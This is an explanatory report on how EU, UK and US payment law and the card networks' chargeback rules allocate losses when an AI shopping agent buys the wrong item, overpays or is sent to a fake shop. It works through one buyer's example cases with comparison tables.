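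### The EU's new fraud refunds

Article 59 of the EU Payment Services Regulation requires a payment provider to refund a consumer's full loss from bank impersonation fraud, but only if the fraudster used a phone number, email address or other channel attributed to that provider. The consumer must notify the provider and report the fraud to the police. The provider then has 15 business days to pay or explain its refusal, and it must prove any fraud or gross negligence by the consumer.

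Parliament's April 2024 version would also have covered fraudsters posing as "any other relevant entity of a public or private nature", which could have included a well-known retailer (Better Regulation, *Article 59 Impersonation fraud*, 2024). Negotiators dropped these words. According to the agreed text's recitals, refunding every fraudulent payment would be disproportionate and very costly, and might make customers less vigilant.

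Other refunds depend on how the banks behaved, regardless of whom the fraudster impersonated. Under Article 65, the payer's bank must suspend a payment if it has objectively justified reasons to suspect fraud. If it lets such a payment through, the payer bears no loss unless the payer acted fraudulently. Article 69 protects the payer in the same way if the recipient's bank releases the money despite "clear and incontrovertible" reasons to suspect fraud. In both cases the bank has the burden of proof, but a payment being unusual is not enough by itself to justify suspicion.

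Article 83 requires both banks to monitor payments. If the payer's bank cannot provide evidence that both did so, it must refund the payment. Read literally, this rule applies even without fraud, so a customer who regretted an honest purchase could ask for the evidence and demand a refund if the bank did not provide it. Article 54 somewhat supports this reading, because it lists claims under Article 83 among those that can lead to the correction of an authorised payment, and allows up to 18 months to make them.

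But the monitoring is meant to support authentication and stop fraud, and a court may be reluctant to order a refund for a customer who keeps the espresso machine just because a log is missing. Banks will presumably keep these records automatically, so few customers are likely to win this way.

A bank that refunds a customer will want to recover the money from somebody else. Negotiators discussed making large technology companies liable but kept only a right for banks to recover from firms that host illegal content, according to Freshfields' *PSD3/PSR* (2026). That right applies only if the host has lost its usual legal protection, for example by leaving a scam page online after learning about it. An agent provider whose software only reads the page does not host it, so the bank would need another basis for a claim against the provider.

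### If the fraudster deceived only the agent

A fraudster can mislead an agent without contacting its user, for instance by planting text on a web page that directs the agent to a fake shop. The British scheme covers fraud in which someone manipulates, deceives or persuades *a consumer* into making a transfer. If Maya approves a payment on a screen that presents the fake shop as genuine, she has been deceived, and it should not matter that the deception reached her through software.

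The claim is weaker if the agent pays under a standing instruction without showing Maya anything. Her bank could argue that she authorised the payment in advance and that nobody deceived her, which would leave her without a refund under either set of rules. She would do better to argue that she never consented to this payment. If she is right, the payment is unauthorised and the £85,000 cap does not apply.

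Article 59 of the EU regulation has the same problem because it also refers to manipulation of the consumer. A forged email from the bank that only the agent reads may not qualify, even if the agent then moves the money. Articles 65 and 69 depend on whether a payment is fraudulent, so they should apply whether the agent or the person was deceived. The regulation also treats a payment as unauthorised if a third party initiated or modified it without the user's consent. That would help a user whose agent was controlled by an attacker, unless she approved the altered payment herself.

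None of these fraud rules covers an agent's mistake when nobody has tried to deceive anyone. If the agent misreads the voltage and the shop is genuine, the shop delivered what the agent ordered, and no bank could have spotted the mistake by looking for signs of fraud. The British scheme also excludes ordinary disputes with genuine sellers, including those over faulty goods.

### Section 75 and British credit cards

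Section 75 of the UK's Consumer Credit Act 1974 applies even when there was no fraud. If a supplier misrepresented the goods or broke the contract, a buyer who paid by credit card can bring the same claim against the card issuer as against the supplier. The item's cash price must be more than £100 and no more than £30,000. The section does not cover debit cards. The issuer is liable for the whole claim even if the buyer put only a deposit on the card, and it can seek to recover the money from the supplier.

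Section 75 makes the card issuer liable only if the buyer has a claim against the supplier, so it does not cover her own agent's mistakes. A shop that accurately describes and delivers a 110-volt machine has normally done nothing wrong, so the issuer is not liable either.

The buyer, the card issuer and the supplier must also be linked. Card-network arrangements normally provide this link, but an intermediary that takes the card payment can break it. In *Steiner v National Westminster Bank* (2022), the High Court ruled against a timeshare buyer whose card payment had gone to a trustee company instead of the seller.

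An AI agent that chooses the goods and enters a card token at the shop's own checkout should not break the link, because the shop still receives the card payment. The link is more likely to break if another company collects the money first, or if the agent spends from a balance that the user topped up by credit card. An agent provider that buys and resells the goods would be the supplier, so the card issuer could be liable for the provider's breach of contract.

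### What Maya could recover from her bank

The table compares Maya's rights in the euro area today with those she would have in Britain, where the same prices would be in pounds.

| Case | Euro area | Britain, bank transfer | Britain, credit card |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: the screen shows 110 volts | No refund | No refund | No refund if the shop described the machine correctly |
| B: the screen omits the voltage | No refund | No refund | Section 75 claim only if the shop misled her or broke the contract |
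| C: the merchant takes 430 instead of 380 | Refund of at least the extra €50 as unauthorised | Does not normally arise | Refund of at least the extra £50 as unauthorised, or a section 75 claim for the overcharge |
| D: the shop is a fake | Usually no refund | £280 to £380 | £380 under section 75 if the link is intact |

In Case B, the result depends on the shop's own description of the machine. If its website stated the voltage and the agent left it out, the shop did not mislead Maya. If the website said the machine would work in any British kitchen, she could claim against the issuer. Case C does not normally arise with a bank transfer because the payer's side sets the amount.

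In Case D, if the buyer paid by bank transfer, the British scheme would refund the £380, less any excess. If she paid by credit card, she could recover the full amount under Section 75, because the shop never delivered the machine. If she paid by debit card, she would have neither right.

The EU Payment Services Regulation would help her only slightly in Case D. Article 59 would not apply because the fraudster posed as a shop, so she would have to rely on the banks' failure to stop a suspicious payment. If earlier victims had reported the fake shop's account, the recipient's bank would find it much harder to defend releasing her money.

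## How does United States law treat an agent's mistake on debit and credit cards?

In the United States, a user who approves an agent's mistaken purchase normally bears the loss, whether she used a debit or credit card. The type of card matters when the merchant is at fault. A credit cardholder can dispute a purchase that never arrived or was not what the merchant agreed to sell, but federal law gives a debit cardholder no such right. American law also protects a user less than European law does when her agent exceeds its instructions, because someone who gives another party the means to pay can be responsible for whatever that party spends.

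The Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 covers debit cards and most other electronic payments from consumer accounts. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, sets the detailed rules in Regulation E. According to Goodwin, state law governs business payments and wire transfers instead. Under state law, a bank and its customer can agree on a commercially reasonable security procedure. If the bank follows it in good faith, the payment generally binds the customer even if nobody authorised it. A small firm whose agent pays its invoices therefore has much less protection than a consumer.

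### Giving someone the means to pay

Under Regulation E, a transfer is unauthorised only if someone other than the consumer initiated it without actual authority and the consumer received no benefit from it. The definition excludes transfers by anyone to whom the consumer "furnished the access device", meaning a card, code or other means of access that the consumer can use to start a transfer.

Suppose Maya lends her brother her debit card to buy $40 of groceries and he buys a $900 television. She is liable for the $900 because she gave him the card, even though he had no authority to buy the television. An official comment by the CFPB (2016) makes the consumer "fully liable" when someone they gave the card to, such as a family member or co-worker, exceeds the authority given. If a thief had taken the card and bought the television, Maya would have owed at most $50, provided she reported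 the theft promptly.

The exclusion ends when the consumer notifies the bank that the person's transfers are no longer authorised; telling only that person is not enough. By the same logic, a user who tells an agent to stop buying, or removes a card from its wallet, should also tell the bank.

In October 2026, CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* reported that large American banks were detecting outside agents in customers' accounts, often because customers had shared a username or password. Customers who shared their login details come closest to the brother example, because those details are plainly a means of access.

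A consumer who gave up an access device because of fraud or robbery keeps her protection. Lande (2026), in *New Reg E Liability*, asks whether this rule could help a user whose agent orders 260 chicken nuggets, on the theory that the user shared the card details believing the agent would not do this. It probably could not in an ordinary case, because a provider whose software makes a mistake has not defrauded anyone. The argument would be stronger if the provider had lied about what the agent could do.

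### Is software a "person"?

The definition of an unauthorised transfer and the furnished-device exclusion both refer to a "person". The CFPB's *§ 1005.2 Definitions* says this means a natural person or an organisation, such as a corporation, partnership or government agency. An AI agent is neither, so the exclusion might not apply to it.

This argument helps Maya little, because she loses either way. If a court treats the agent as a tool, like a browser, then she initiated the payment herself, and a payment by the consumer cannot be unauthorised. If the court instead focuses on the agent provider, the exclusion applies, because the provider is a corporation, which is a person, and Maya gave it access to her account.

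Maya has a better case if an attacker takes control of the agent, because the attacker is a person and she never gave the attacker anything. Her bank might reply that she furnished the device to the provider and that the payment came through the provider's software. But the regulation focuses on who initiated the transfer, so a court would have to decide whether the attacker or the provider did.

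### Does a token count as a furnished device?

In a wallet such as ChatGPT Wallet, the agent gets a payment token instead of the real card number. The bank could still argue that the token is an access device, because the CFPB's *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions* ends its list of examples with "other means" of initiating a transfer. It could also argue that Maya furnished the token indirectly by putting her card in the wallet.

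Maya would answer that an access device is something the consumer can use, but she never saw the token and could not have typed it into a website. The token also came from the network, not from her. The bank's argument seems somewhat stronger if adding a card lets the agent obtain tokens repeatedly without asking her. It is weaker if each token works for a single approved order, but that hardly matters because Maya has authorised that order anyway.

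Whether a token counts as a furnished device matters most for standing instructions. If it does not, the bank must show that whoever initiated the payment had actual authority. If the user set a $400 limit, the provider has no actual authority to spend $900, so a user who relied on a token might have a refund claim that a user who pasted in a card number would not.

An agent provider could also have duties under Regulation E, which defines a financial institution to include a company that issues an access device and agrees to provide electronic transfers, even if it holds no account. A wallet that holds a balance can be a prepaid account under the rules, and the company holding that balance may then have to investigate errors much as a bank does. A wallet that only stores card details is not a prepaid account.

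### Deadlines and limits for debit cards

If a payment is unauthorised, the consumer's share of the loss depends on how quickly she reports it. The eCFR's *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers* sets these limits:

| When the consumer notifies the bank | Most she can lose |
|---|---|
| Within two business days of learning that the device was lost or stolen | $50 |
| Later than that | $500 |
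| More than 60 days after the bank sent a statement showing an unauthorised transfer | No fixed limit on transfers made after the 60 days and before she reports |

Under the $500 tier, the consumer bears up to $50 of what the thief took in the first two business days, plus any later losses that the bank proves prompt notice would have prevented, up to a total of $500. If a thief takes $200 in the first two days and a preventable $300 later, she owes $50 plus $300, or $350. If the later amount is $700, she owes $500 rather than $750. The bank must extend these deadlines if extenuating circumstances, such as a stay in hospital, caused the delay.

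Carelessness does not raise the limits on a consumer's liability. Under the official commentary, a consumer who writes her PIN on her debit card keeps the same protection. In Europe, doing so could make her liable for the entire loss. American law treats a consumer more strictly if she gives her card to someone else than if she loses it through carelessness.

To dispute a payment, the consumer must normally notify the bank within 60 days of the statement that first shows the error. A phone call is enough, though the bank can ask for written confirmation. The bank has ten business days to investigate, or up to 45 days (90 for debit-card purchases) if it provisionally credits the account. It must correct an error within one business day of finding it. If it finds no error, it must explain why and can take back the provisional credit.

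The bank has to prove that a disputed transfer was authorised. A consumer who wins in court can also recover legal fees, so a lawyer might take a $380 case that would otherwise cost more than it was worth.

Regulation E covers only certain kinds of error, including unauthorised transfers, incorrect transfers and bookkeeping mistakes by the bank. It does not cover a purchase that merely disappoints the buyer. If the bank sent the requested amount to the requested shop, it is hard to call the transfer incorrect just because the agent chose the wrong product.

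Banks cannot use their terms to avoid these rules, because the Act invalidates any agreement that waives a consumer's rights under it. In November 2026, Wells Fargo told customers that they are responsible for what their AI agents do with their money, according to PYMNTS's *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents* (2026). Such a term adds little to existing law if a customer has furnished an access device, and it cannot remove her protection if she has not. It could still discourage people from making valid claims.

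### Credit cards and apparent authority

The Truth in Lending Act and its Regulation Z limit a cardholder's liability for unauthorised credit-card use to $50. The issuer must prove either that the use was authorised or that it has met the conditions for holding the cardholder liable. The cardholder usually owes nothing for an unauthorised online purchase made with the card number alone, because the issuer had no way to identify who used the card. A fingerprint or face scan might provide one.

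Use is unauthorised only if the person using the card had no *actual, implied or apparent authority* and the cardholder received no benefit. Actual authority is permission the cardholder gave. Implied authority covers what naturally goes with that permission, such as paying a hotel's compulsory resort fee when the cardholder has asked the person to book the hotel. Apparent authority exists when the cardholder's own conduct makes it reasonable for others, such as the merchant or issuer, to believe that the person has permission.

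The official commentary to Regulation Z includes an example similar to the brother one, in which a cardholder who gives her card to someone who overspends is liable until she tells the issuer that this person may no longer use it. Using a credit card therefore doesn't avoid the furnished-device problem, although many consumers might assume it does.

An agent that spends $900 instead of $400 has no actual authority for the purchase. But the user connected her card to it, and the merchant saw a valid token with no sign of the lower limit. An issuer could argue that this created apparent authority, and Goodwin thinks the standard "arguably" covers such an agent. But apparent authority concerns people and organisations, so the issuer would probably have to attribute it to the provider rather than the software.

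A claim can also fail on the benefit requirement. In *Citibank v. Gifesman* (2001), a Connecticut appeals court ruled that a cardholder who received $25 a month for letting someone be a secondary user on his account could not call the charges unauthorised, even if another person had made them, because he benefited from the arrangement. A user who keeps and uses what the agent bought will have a similar problem. It is less clear whether an espresso machine that does not work in her kitchen is a benefit, and she would be wise to offer to return it.

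### When ignoring the statements creates authority

In *Minskoff v. American Express* (1996), a federal appeals court considered what happens when a cardholder does not read his statements. Edward Minskoff ran a property company, and his assistant fraudulently obtained American Express cards without his knowledge. She charged large sums to them for more than a year. American Express sent monthly statements listing the charges, but she handled the mail and paid the bills with company money.

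The court held that Minskoff's negligence did not give her apparent authority to obtain the cards. But his failure to examine the first statement, once he had a reasonable opportunity to do so, gave her apparent authority for later charges, so the $50 limit did not apply to them. The court thought that cardholders were better placed than issuers to discover this kind of fraud, and that Congress had not meant to protect negligence that helped it continue.

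This reasoning applies fairly easily to an agent that makes small purchases every week. If the agent starts buying an expensive brand of coffee and its user ignores six months of statements, the issuer can argue that she let the agent appear authorised. The issuer would find it harder to argue that she lost her protection on the first order, before any statement existed.

*Minskoff* is less useful to an issuer in a dispute over the approve button, because the negligence in that case was a failure to check past charges over many months, not a three-second glance at one approval screen. In Case A the issuer doesn't need to show apparent authority anyway, because Maya approved the payment herself.

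### When the merchant does not deliver as agreed

A credit cardholder can also dispute a *billing error*. Billing errors include unauthorised charges, wrong amounts, and charges for goods that the consumer or her "designee" did not accept or that the merchant did not deliver as agreed, for example because it sent the wrong item or quantity. They do not include complaints about the quality of goods that the buyer has accepted.

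The cardholder must dispute the error in writing within 60 days after the issuer sends the first statement showing it. The issuer must acknowledge the letter within 30 days, unless it resolves the dispute sooner, and must resolve the dispute within two billing cycles or 90 days, whichever is shorter. Until then, the cardholder can withhold the disputed amount, and the issuer may not report it as overdue.

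The official commentary gives the example of a buyer who refuses goods because they do not match the contract, which suggests that "not accepted" does not cover every parcel a buyer refuses at the door. Goodwin warns merchants about customers who dislike what their agent chose and present this as a failure of acceptance or delivery. A careful issuer should reject such a claim, but it would first have to establish what the merchant agreed to sell.

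If an agent can be the user's "designee", a merchant might argue that the agent accepted a digital product, such as software or a ticket, the moment it arrived. This argument is less plausible for a physical machine, because acceptance normally follows a reasonable opportunity to inspect the goods, and the agent cannot inspect them.

Separately, a cardholder can raise against the issuer most *claims and defences* that she has against the merchant, which resembles the British Section 75. The conditions are stricter:

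- The purchase must have cost more than $50.
- It must have taken place in the cardholder's home state or within 100 miles of her billing address.
- She must first have tried in good faith to resolve the dispute with the merchant.
- She can claim only up to the amount still unpaid on that purchase when she first gives notice of the dispute.

The price and distance conditions do not apply in some cases, such as when the issuer is the seller. For online purchases, state law determines where the sale took place, so a cardholder may not know in advance whether she qualifies. The last condition seriously limits cardholders who pay promptly. If Maya has already paid $300 of the $380, she can withhold only $80, whereas a British cardholder could claim the full price and any further losses.

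### Has anyone ruled on an agent's purchase?

No American court or regulator appears to have decided whether an AI agent's purchase was authorised. *Agentic AI Payments*, a January 2026 white paper that the Consumer Bankers Association prepared with the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, found that federal and most state regulators had issued no specific guidance. Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports that financial lawyers expect the question to reach the courts.

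The white paper is based on an autumn 2025 symposium that included banks, technology companies, merchants and consumer advocates. It warns that the furnished-device exclusion may make consumers liable for their agents' mistakes, but calls the exclusion's application to AI "unclear, at best". It asks whether giving an agent account access counts as providing an access device, and what should happen if the agent exceeds its authority or an attacker compromises it. For credit cards, the paper finds it similarly unclear whether letting an agent buy things gives it actual, implied or apparent authority.

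The participants also debated whether an AI agent can be an agent in the legal sense. The standard American definition of an agent is a person who agrees to act on another person's behalf and under that person's control. Software cannot agree to anything, so applying the law on human agents would mean either broadening that definition or treating the provider as the agent.

Goodwin is much more confident and considers the question of liability between user and bank "largely settled". In its view, anyone who gives payment credentials to another person or an AI is responsible for the resulting payments, unless the user had already told the bank that the permission had ended or the bank did not follow its own security procedures. Klungness, Rosenthal and colleagues, in *Is 2026 the Year of Agentic Payments?*, consider it unresolved whether giving an agent access satisfies Regulation E's authorisation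 requirements, and point out that the regulation leaves open what happens if the agent violates its instructions.

Goodwin's view fits a user who pastes her password into a chat, since the exclusion was written for much the same situation. It fits tokens less well, so a bank that relied on it there would be taking some risk. The bankers' white paper is cautious, and the group's members have reason to worry about the uncertainty, since they would have to pay many more refunds if courts sided with users.

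These disagreements mostly concern payments that nobody approves individually. The white paper defines agentic payments as ones in which the consumer takes no active part at the moment of authorisation, and Goodwin also describes agents paying without human review. A user who taps "approve" on a particular order can no longer make most of the arguments that these lawyers find difficult.

State regulators have started to look at the issue. Pizzolato's *New York's top financial regulator zeroing in on agentic commerce* (2026) reports that the regulator wants to maintain long-standing consumer protections as AI use grows. California is examining whether major banks unfairly shift losses to customers who give agents access to their accounts, according to PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026). Neither effort is a ruling, and any change to Regulation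 E would be a separate process.

The payment method may matter more than either regulation. Klungness and colleagues note that regulators have not extended Regulation E's protections to payments made directly in cryptocurrency. If an agent pays this way because the fees are lower, its user could lose protections she assumed came with every payment.

### Maya's cases in dollars

Suppose Maya lived in the United States and asked for a 110-volt machine under $400, but the agent chose a 220-volt one. On her kitchen's supply of about 120 volts, it would barely heat up. The table shows what she would get back under federal law. It leaves out the card networks' own rules, which can be more generous.

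| Case | Debit card | Credit card |
|---|---|---|
| A: the screen shows the wrong voltage | Nothing | Nothing if the shop described the machine correctly |
| B: the screen omits the voltage | Nothing | $380 if the shop agreed to supply a 110-volt machine; otherwise probably nothing |
| C: the merchant takes $430 instead of $380 | $50 | $50 |
| D: the shop is a fake | Probably nothing | $380 |

In Case A, Maya authorised the payment and the shop delivered what it had offered. Neither regulation makes a bank or card issuer responsible for her agent's choice. Case B is the same for a debit card, because she still approved paying this shop $380, despite the missing voltage. With a credit card, the outcome depends on what the shop agreed to sell. If its website promised a machine for American kitchens, she can refuse the machine and report a billing error. If the website gave the correct voltage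 and the agent left it out, the shop delivered as agreed.

In Case C, the legal label could determine whether Maya recovers the $50 overcharge. She should get all of it back if she reports an incorrect transfer on a debit card or a wrong amount on a credit card. If she reported unauthorised use instead, a credit card issuer could in theory hold her liable for the first $50, which is the whole overcharge. A debit card bank might argue that she furnished her card details to the merchant, which then exceeded its authority. That would be a strange way to treat an ordinary overcharge, and reporting an "incorrect transfer" avoids the problem.

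Credit and debit cards differ most in Case D. Because the goods never arrived, a credit cardholder can report a billing error for $380 without proving that anyone deceived her. Regulation E has no equivalent for debit cards. Maya could argue that the payment was unauthorised because the fake shop obtained her token through fraud and used it to initiate the transfer. Her bank would reply that she initiated the payment herself and that the fraudster took only what she had approved. The bank probably has the better argument, although hers is not hopeless. It would be even harder for her to claim that the fraudster initiated an ordinary bank transfer.

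Regulation E, which applies to debit cards, mainly covers unauthorized access to the consumer's account and errors in moving the money. Regulation Z covers those risks for credit cards too, but a credit-card buyer has not yet paid when the bill arrives, and Congress also let her withhold payment from a merchant that broke its promise. An AI agent's mistake falls outside both regulations if no thief was involved and the merchant kept its promise.

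The wallet's design would matter more if the agent could pay without the user's approval. Suppose Maya sets a $400 limit and the agent spends $900 on a machine. She tries to return it unused, but the shop refuses. If she gave the agent her debit-card number, she probably bears the full $900. If the agent used a token that a court does not consider her to have furnished, she has a fair claim that the payment was unauthorised and that she owes $50 or less. With a credit card, the issuer would argue that the agent had apparent authority, and she might well lose.

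## Can the user get the money back through the card network?

The user usually can't get the money back if the merchant delivered what the agent ordered. Card networks let an issuer take a payment back through a *chargeback*, but only for set reasons, and a poor choice by the buyer's own agent is not among them. American Express has promised to cover some agent errors on its US credit cards, but describes this as a future benefit.

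Chargebacks come from the card networks' own rules, not legislation. They exist alongside legal refund rights and matter most where those rights are weak, for example when someone pays by debit card and the shop never delivers. The user cannot start a chargeback herself. Visa writes its rules for the financial institutions in its network and tells cardholders with payment questions to contact their issuer. Maya therefore has to persuade her bank that her complaint fits one of the permitted reasons.

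### Who holds the loss at each stage

If Maya pays €380 by card and then complains, the loss can change hands several times:

1. **Claim.** Maya tells the issuer what went wrong. She is still €380 out of pocket.
2. **Provisional credit.** The issuer often credits her account while it looks into the claim, so the issuer now carries the loss.
3. **Chargeback.** The issuer picks a *reason code*, and the network takes the money back from the acquirer, which takes it from the merchant. The merchant now carries the loss and usually pays a fee as well. If the merchant has disappeared or gone bankrupt, the acquirer carries the loss.
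4. **Evidence.** The merchant can give up or send evidence, such as the product page and proof of delivery. If it contests the claim in time, the money normally goes back to its side and the issuer carries the loss again.
5. **Pre-arbitration.** An issuer that finds the evidence unconvincing can challenge it once more. The acquirer then accepts the loss or refuses.
6. **Arbitration.** The network decides. The loser bears the disputed amount and the network's fees, typically several hundred dollars.

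If the issuer loses or drops the dispute, it will normally reverse the provisional credit, and Maya will again have lost the €380. It cannot do this if the law independently entitles her to a refund.

Few people would pay several hundred dollars in arbitration fees over a €380 espresso machine, so most disputes of this size end before arbitration. For Mastercard payments, a guide by the acquirer Elavon lists time limits of 45 days for the rebuttal, 45 for the bank to open pre-arbitration, 30 for the response and 10 for the bank to escalate. A dispute that uses all of this time takes 130 days to reach arbitration.

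Visa cardholders typically have 120 days to file a dispute, and up to 540 in some cases, according to Chargeflow, which sells chargeback software. Merchants have much less time to respond. Chargeflow says the acquirer Adyen, for example, gives them 9 days for disputes over domestic payments in the United States and Canada and 18 days elsewhere. Mastercard's limits also vary by reason, region and stage, so no single figure applies to every dispute.

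### The reasons an issuer can give

The main reasons for disputing a charge fall into four groups. Visa has a separate code for each problem, while Mastercard puts many of them under one broad code.

| Reason | Visa | Mastercard | Typical complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 10.4 for online payments | 4837 | "Somebody else used my card" |
| Goods not received, or not as described | 13.1, 13.3 | 4853 | "The parcel never came" or "They sent a different model" |
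| Cancelled or returned goods | 13.6, 13.7 | 4853 | "I sent it back and they kept my money" |
| Processing errors | 12.5 (wrong amount), 12.6 (duplicate) | 4834 | "They charged me twice" |

The complaint "my agent chose the wrong thing" fits none of these if the merchant delivered what the agent ordered. In Case A, Maya approved the payment herself, so she cannot honestly report fraud. The machine arrived and the amount was correct. A "not as described" claim depends on whether the goods match the merchant's description, and the shop described a 110-volt machine. Maya told the agent she wanted 220 volts, but the shop never saw that request.

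Chaira Mekkaoui, a Redbridge consultant formerly of Visa, points out that the networks did not write the reason codes to test whether an agent stayed within its authority. In *Agentic commerce liability is still being written*, Reshmi Suresh, head of agentic commerce at the acquirer Worldpay, says that a shopper whose agent bought the wrong item is making a dispute claim rather than a fraud claim, and that no framework clearly settles who absorbs the cost.

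That seems right for purchases nobody approved individually. But when the user did approve the order, the existing rules fairly clearly favour the merchant. Suresh's own article says merchants can often win when a shopper disputes a purchase as "not what I wanted".

Contesting a dispute takes time, even for a merchant who wins. Some merchants won't contest a small dispute, and others will miss the deadline for sending evidence, so Maya could get her €380 back in Case A even though the rules are against her. Banks also have a reason to avoid long investigations. Mastercard, working with the research firm Datos Insights, estimated that processing a dispute costs American institutions $9.08 to $10.32. A bank might therefore write off a $12 complaint, but probably not one for €380.

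### Sending the machine back

Maya's best chance of getting her money back in Case A is to return the machine. If the shop accepts returns but doesn't refund her after she sends it back, she has an ordinary chargeback claim for a missing credit. That claim depends on the shop's returns policy, not on the agent's mistake. The issuer will need her to describe the machine, because it usually cannot see what she bought. Forte's *Visa updates and clarifications to dispute rules language* reports that Visa decided to require issuers to describe the goods in detail when they dispute a payment for cancelled merchandise.

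If the shop does not accept returns, the outcome depends on whether it properly disclosed this before the sale. Online shops usually do so with a notice or a box to tick at checkout, but an agent may tick the box without showing its user the notice. Maya could argue that nobody told her, and the shop could answer that it told her agent. The networks' rules are written for a human at the checkout, so an issuer could reasonably side with either of them. An approval screen that included the returns policy would settle the dispute in the shop's favour.

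### How 3-D Secure moves fraud losses

A fraud claim appeals to cardholders because the card networks promise "zero liability" for unauthorised payments, subject to conditions. Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* explains that the issuer generally bears the loss first. The issuer can then pass it to the acquirer, and ultimately the merchant, unless the merchant has enough evidence that the payment was authorised and authenticated.

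Once a card issuer has authenticated a payment through 3-D Secure, it normally cannot charge a fraud loss back to the merchant. At checkout, the merchant's side sends the issuer details of the order and the customer's device. The issuer either authenticates the payment from those details alone or asks the customer to confirm it, for example in the bank's app.

Suppose a thief uses Maya's card details to buy a €380 coat. Without 3-D Secure, the issuer refunds her and takes the money back from the shop, so the shop loses both the coat and the money. If the shop used 3-D Secure and the thief got past the check, the issuer refunds her and bears the loss itself. (If the merchant's side asked to skip strong customer authentication, the merchant usually keeps the fraud risk. If the issuer chose to skip it, the issuer does.)

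The shift only covers fraud. A shop that authenticates its customers perfectly still loses the chargeback if it sends an empty box.

The liability shift also gives the issuer a reason to doubt the cardholder. An issuer that can pass a fraud refund on to the merchant loses little by believing her. After the shift, the issuer pays for the refund itself and has a record that someone approved the payment with her phone or face. Stronger proof of approval therefore protects the merchant first and then helps the issuer contest the cardholder's claim. This is fair when a customer regrets a purchase and falsely reports fraud, but it is harder on someone whose hijacked agent showed her one order and submitted another, because the authentication record may look the same in both cases.

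Suresh expects agent payments to follow this pattern. If the agent authenticates properly and the network issues the token correctly, the issuer generally carries the fraud risk and the cardholder keeps her chargeback rights. The EU Payment Services Regulation may make another party liable, since Mekkaoui reports that whoever performs delegated authentication will be liable if the authentication fails. An agent provider that checked Maya's face for her bank could then owe money if that check failed, but not because the agent chose an item with the wrong voltage.

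### When the merchant says it was you

Many disputes reported as fraud come from the real cardholder, who may be lying or have forgotten the purchase. The industry calls this *friendly fraud* or *first-party fraud*. CardPaymentOptions, a guide for merchants, estimates that it accounts for well over half of all disputes, although any estimate depends on guessing which customers are honest.

Visa's Compelling Evidence 3.0 rule lets a merchant defeat a fraud claim by showing that the same customer had bought from it before without complaint. When Visa introduced the rule in 2023, the merchant needed two earlier payments on the same card, made between 120 and 365 days before the dispute. Both had to match the disputed payment on the IP address or device and at least one other detail, such as the delivery address or customer login. If the evidence qualified, the loss moved to the issuer. Visa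 updated this procedure in its April 2026 rules, according to the payment firm RapidCents.

Mekkaoui writes that Mastercard's *First-Party Trust* programme serves much the same purpose. Both programmes matter most in the United States, where many online payments go through without 3-D Secure. In Europe, authentication settles much of the question before anyone complains. Large platforms benefit most from such evidence because they collect more data about their customers, while a small shop may have little more than an email address and a postal receipt.

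Agents could make this matching less reliable. An agent that shops from its provider's data centre gives the merchant the data centre's IP address instead of Maya's, so her earlier purchases from home would not match. If she has always used the agent, the addresses might match, but thousands of other users would share them, so the match would prove very little about her. Her login and a record of her approval would be better evidence for the merchant.

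None of this should affect an honest user in Case A, who would admit that she tapped "approve". But a bank employee might file her complaint as fraud because no other category fits. The merchant would then produce its evidence, and Maya would appear to have lied, even though her actual complaint was about the voltage.

### The Visa and Mastercard agent programmes

Visa and Mastercard have both built ways for merchants to recognise and accept agents, but neither has said it will pay for an agent's mistakes. Visa's Intelligent Commerce programme gives agents payment tokens. In April 2026 Visa added Intelligent Commerce Connect, a single connection through which agent platforms can register, pass checks and obtain those tokens. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol gives agents cryptographic credentials so that merchants can tell a customer's agent from a malicious bot.

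Mastercard's *Agent Pay* ties a token to a particular agent, a customer's account and the permissions the customer gave. Merchants can accept these payments under their existing card agreements. The Paypers reports that a related Mastercard standard, Verifiable Intent, records the user's approval of the basket if the user is present. An executive at the payment processor Fiserv said the standard would help merchants "strengthen dispute outcomes", according to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Unveils Open Standard to Verify AI Agent Transactions*. That will often make it harder for cardholders to get their money back.

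According to Suresh, "No liability shift exists yet" for agent payments. Suresh works for an acquirer and argues for rules that protect merchants, so the article would probably mention any shift in their favour. If a correctly identified agent buys the wrong machine, these programmes leave the dispute to the ordinary reason codes.

ChatGPT Wallet follows the same approach. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI says users keep their card's protections for eligible disputes with businesses, such as those over defective items. Cardholders could already dispute a charge for a defective item, so the wallet keeps that protection without extending it to the agent's choices.

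Issuers can also block agent purchases. JPMorgan Chase stops agents from shopping with its credit cards when customers have given them their card details, according to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026). Customers who want an agent to pay will probably have to use a token instead, which leaves a better record if something goes wrong.

### A shared record of what the user wanted

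EMVCo, the technical body that manages the specifications for chip cards and 3-D Secure, is working to supply the information that card payments lack. It announced the work in November 2025 and later set up an Agentic Payments Task Force. In September 2026 it asked the industry for feedback on a draft framework that could lead to changes in 3-D Secure and payment tokens.

The draft proposes "Intent Services", which issuers, merchants and others could use before, during or after a payment to register and look up what a consumer had authorised. EMVCo may also develop ways to identify agents and a marker showing that an agent took part, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026).

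PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* gives the example of a consumer who lets an agent spend up to $300 a month on groceries. The first three orders fit within the limit, but the fourth exceeds it, even though the payment credential is valid and the merchant has done nothing wrong. With a shared record, the issuer could see that the limit had been exceeded and decline the order.

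If the order went through anyway, the networks would still have to decide who pays, because EMVCo writes specifications and each network sets its own liability rules. The history of 3-D Secure suggests they might make the merchant bear the loss only if it skipped checking the record. But a monthly spending limit is much easier to check than a product's suitability. To catch Maya's mistake, the record would need to include "220 volts", and somebody would have to compare it with the product page.

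### Does American Express cover agent errors?

American Express announced protection for mistaken purchases by registered agents on 14 April 2026, Fortune (2026) reported. Its own page, American Express' *The next generation of commerce*, says that "in the future" it will protect eligible customers from charges caused by agent error. The outline terms for this *Agent Purchase Protection* set several conditions:

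- The card is a US credit card that American Express itself issued.
- The agent is registered with American Express and uses its developer kit.
- The agent has sent American Express the purchase intent that the cardholder authenticated.
- The purchase departs from that intent.
- The cardholder has first started a return with the merchant, where possible.

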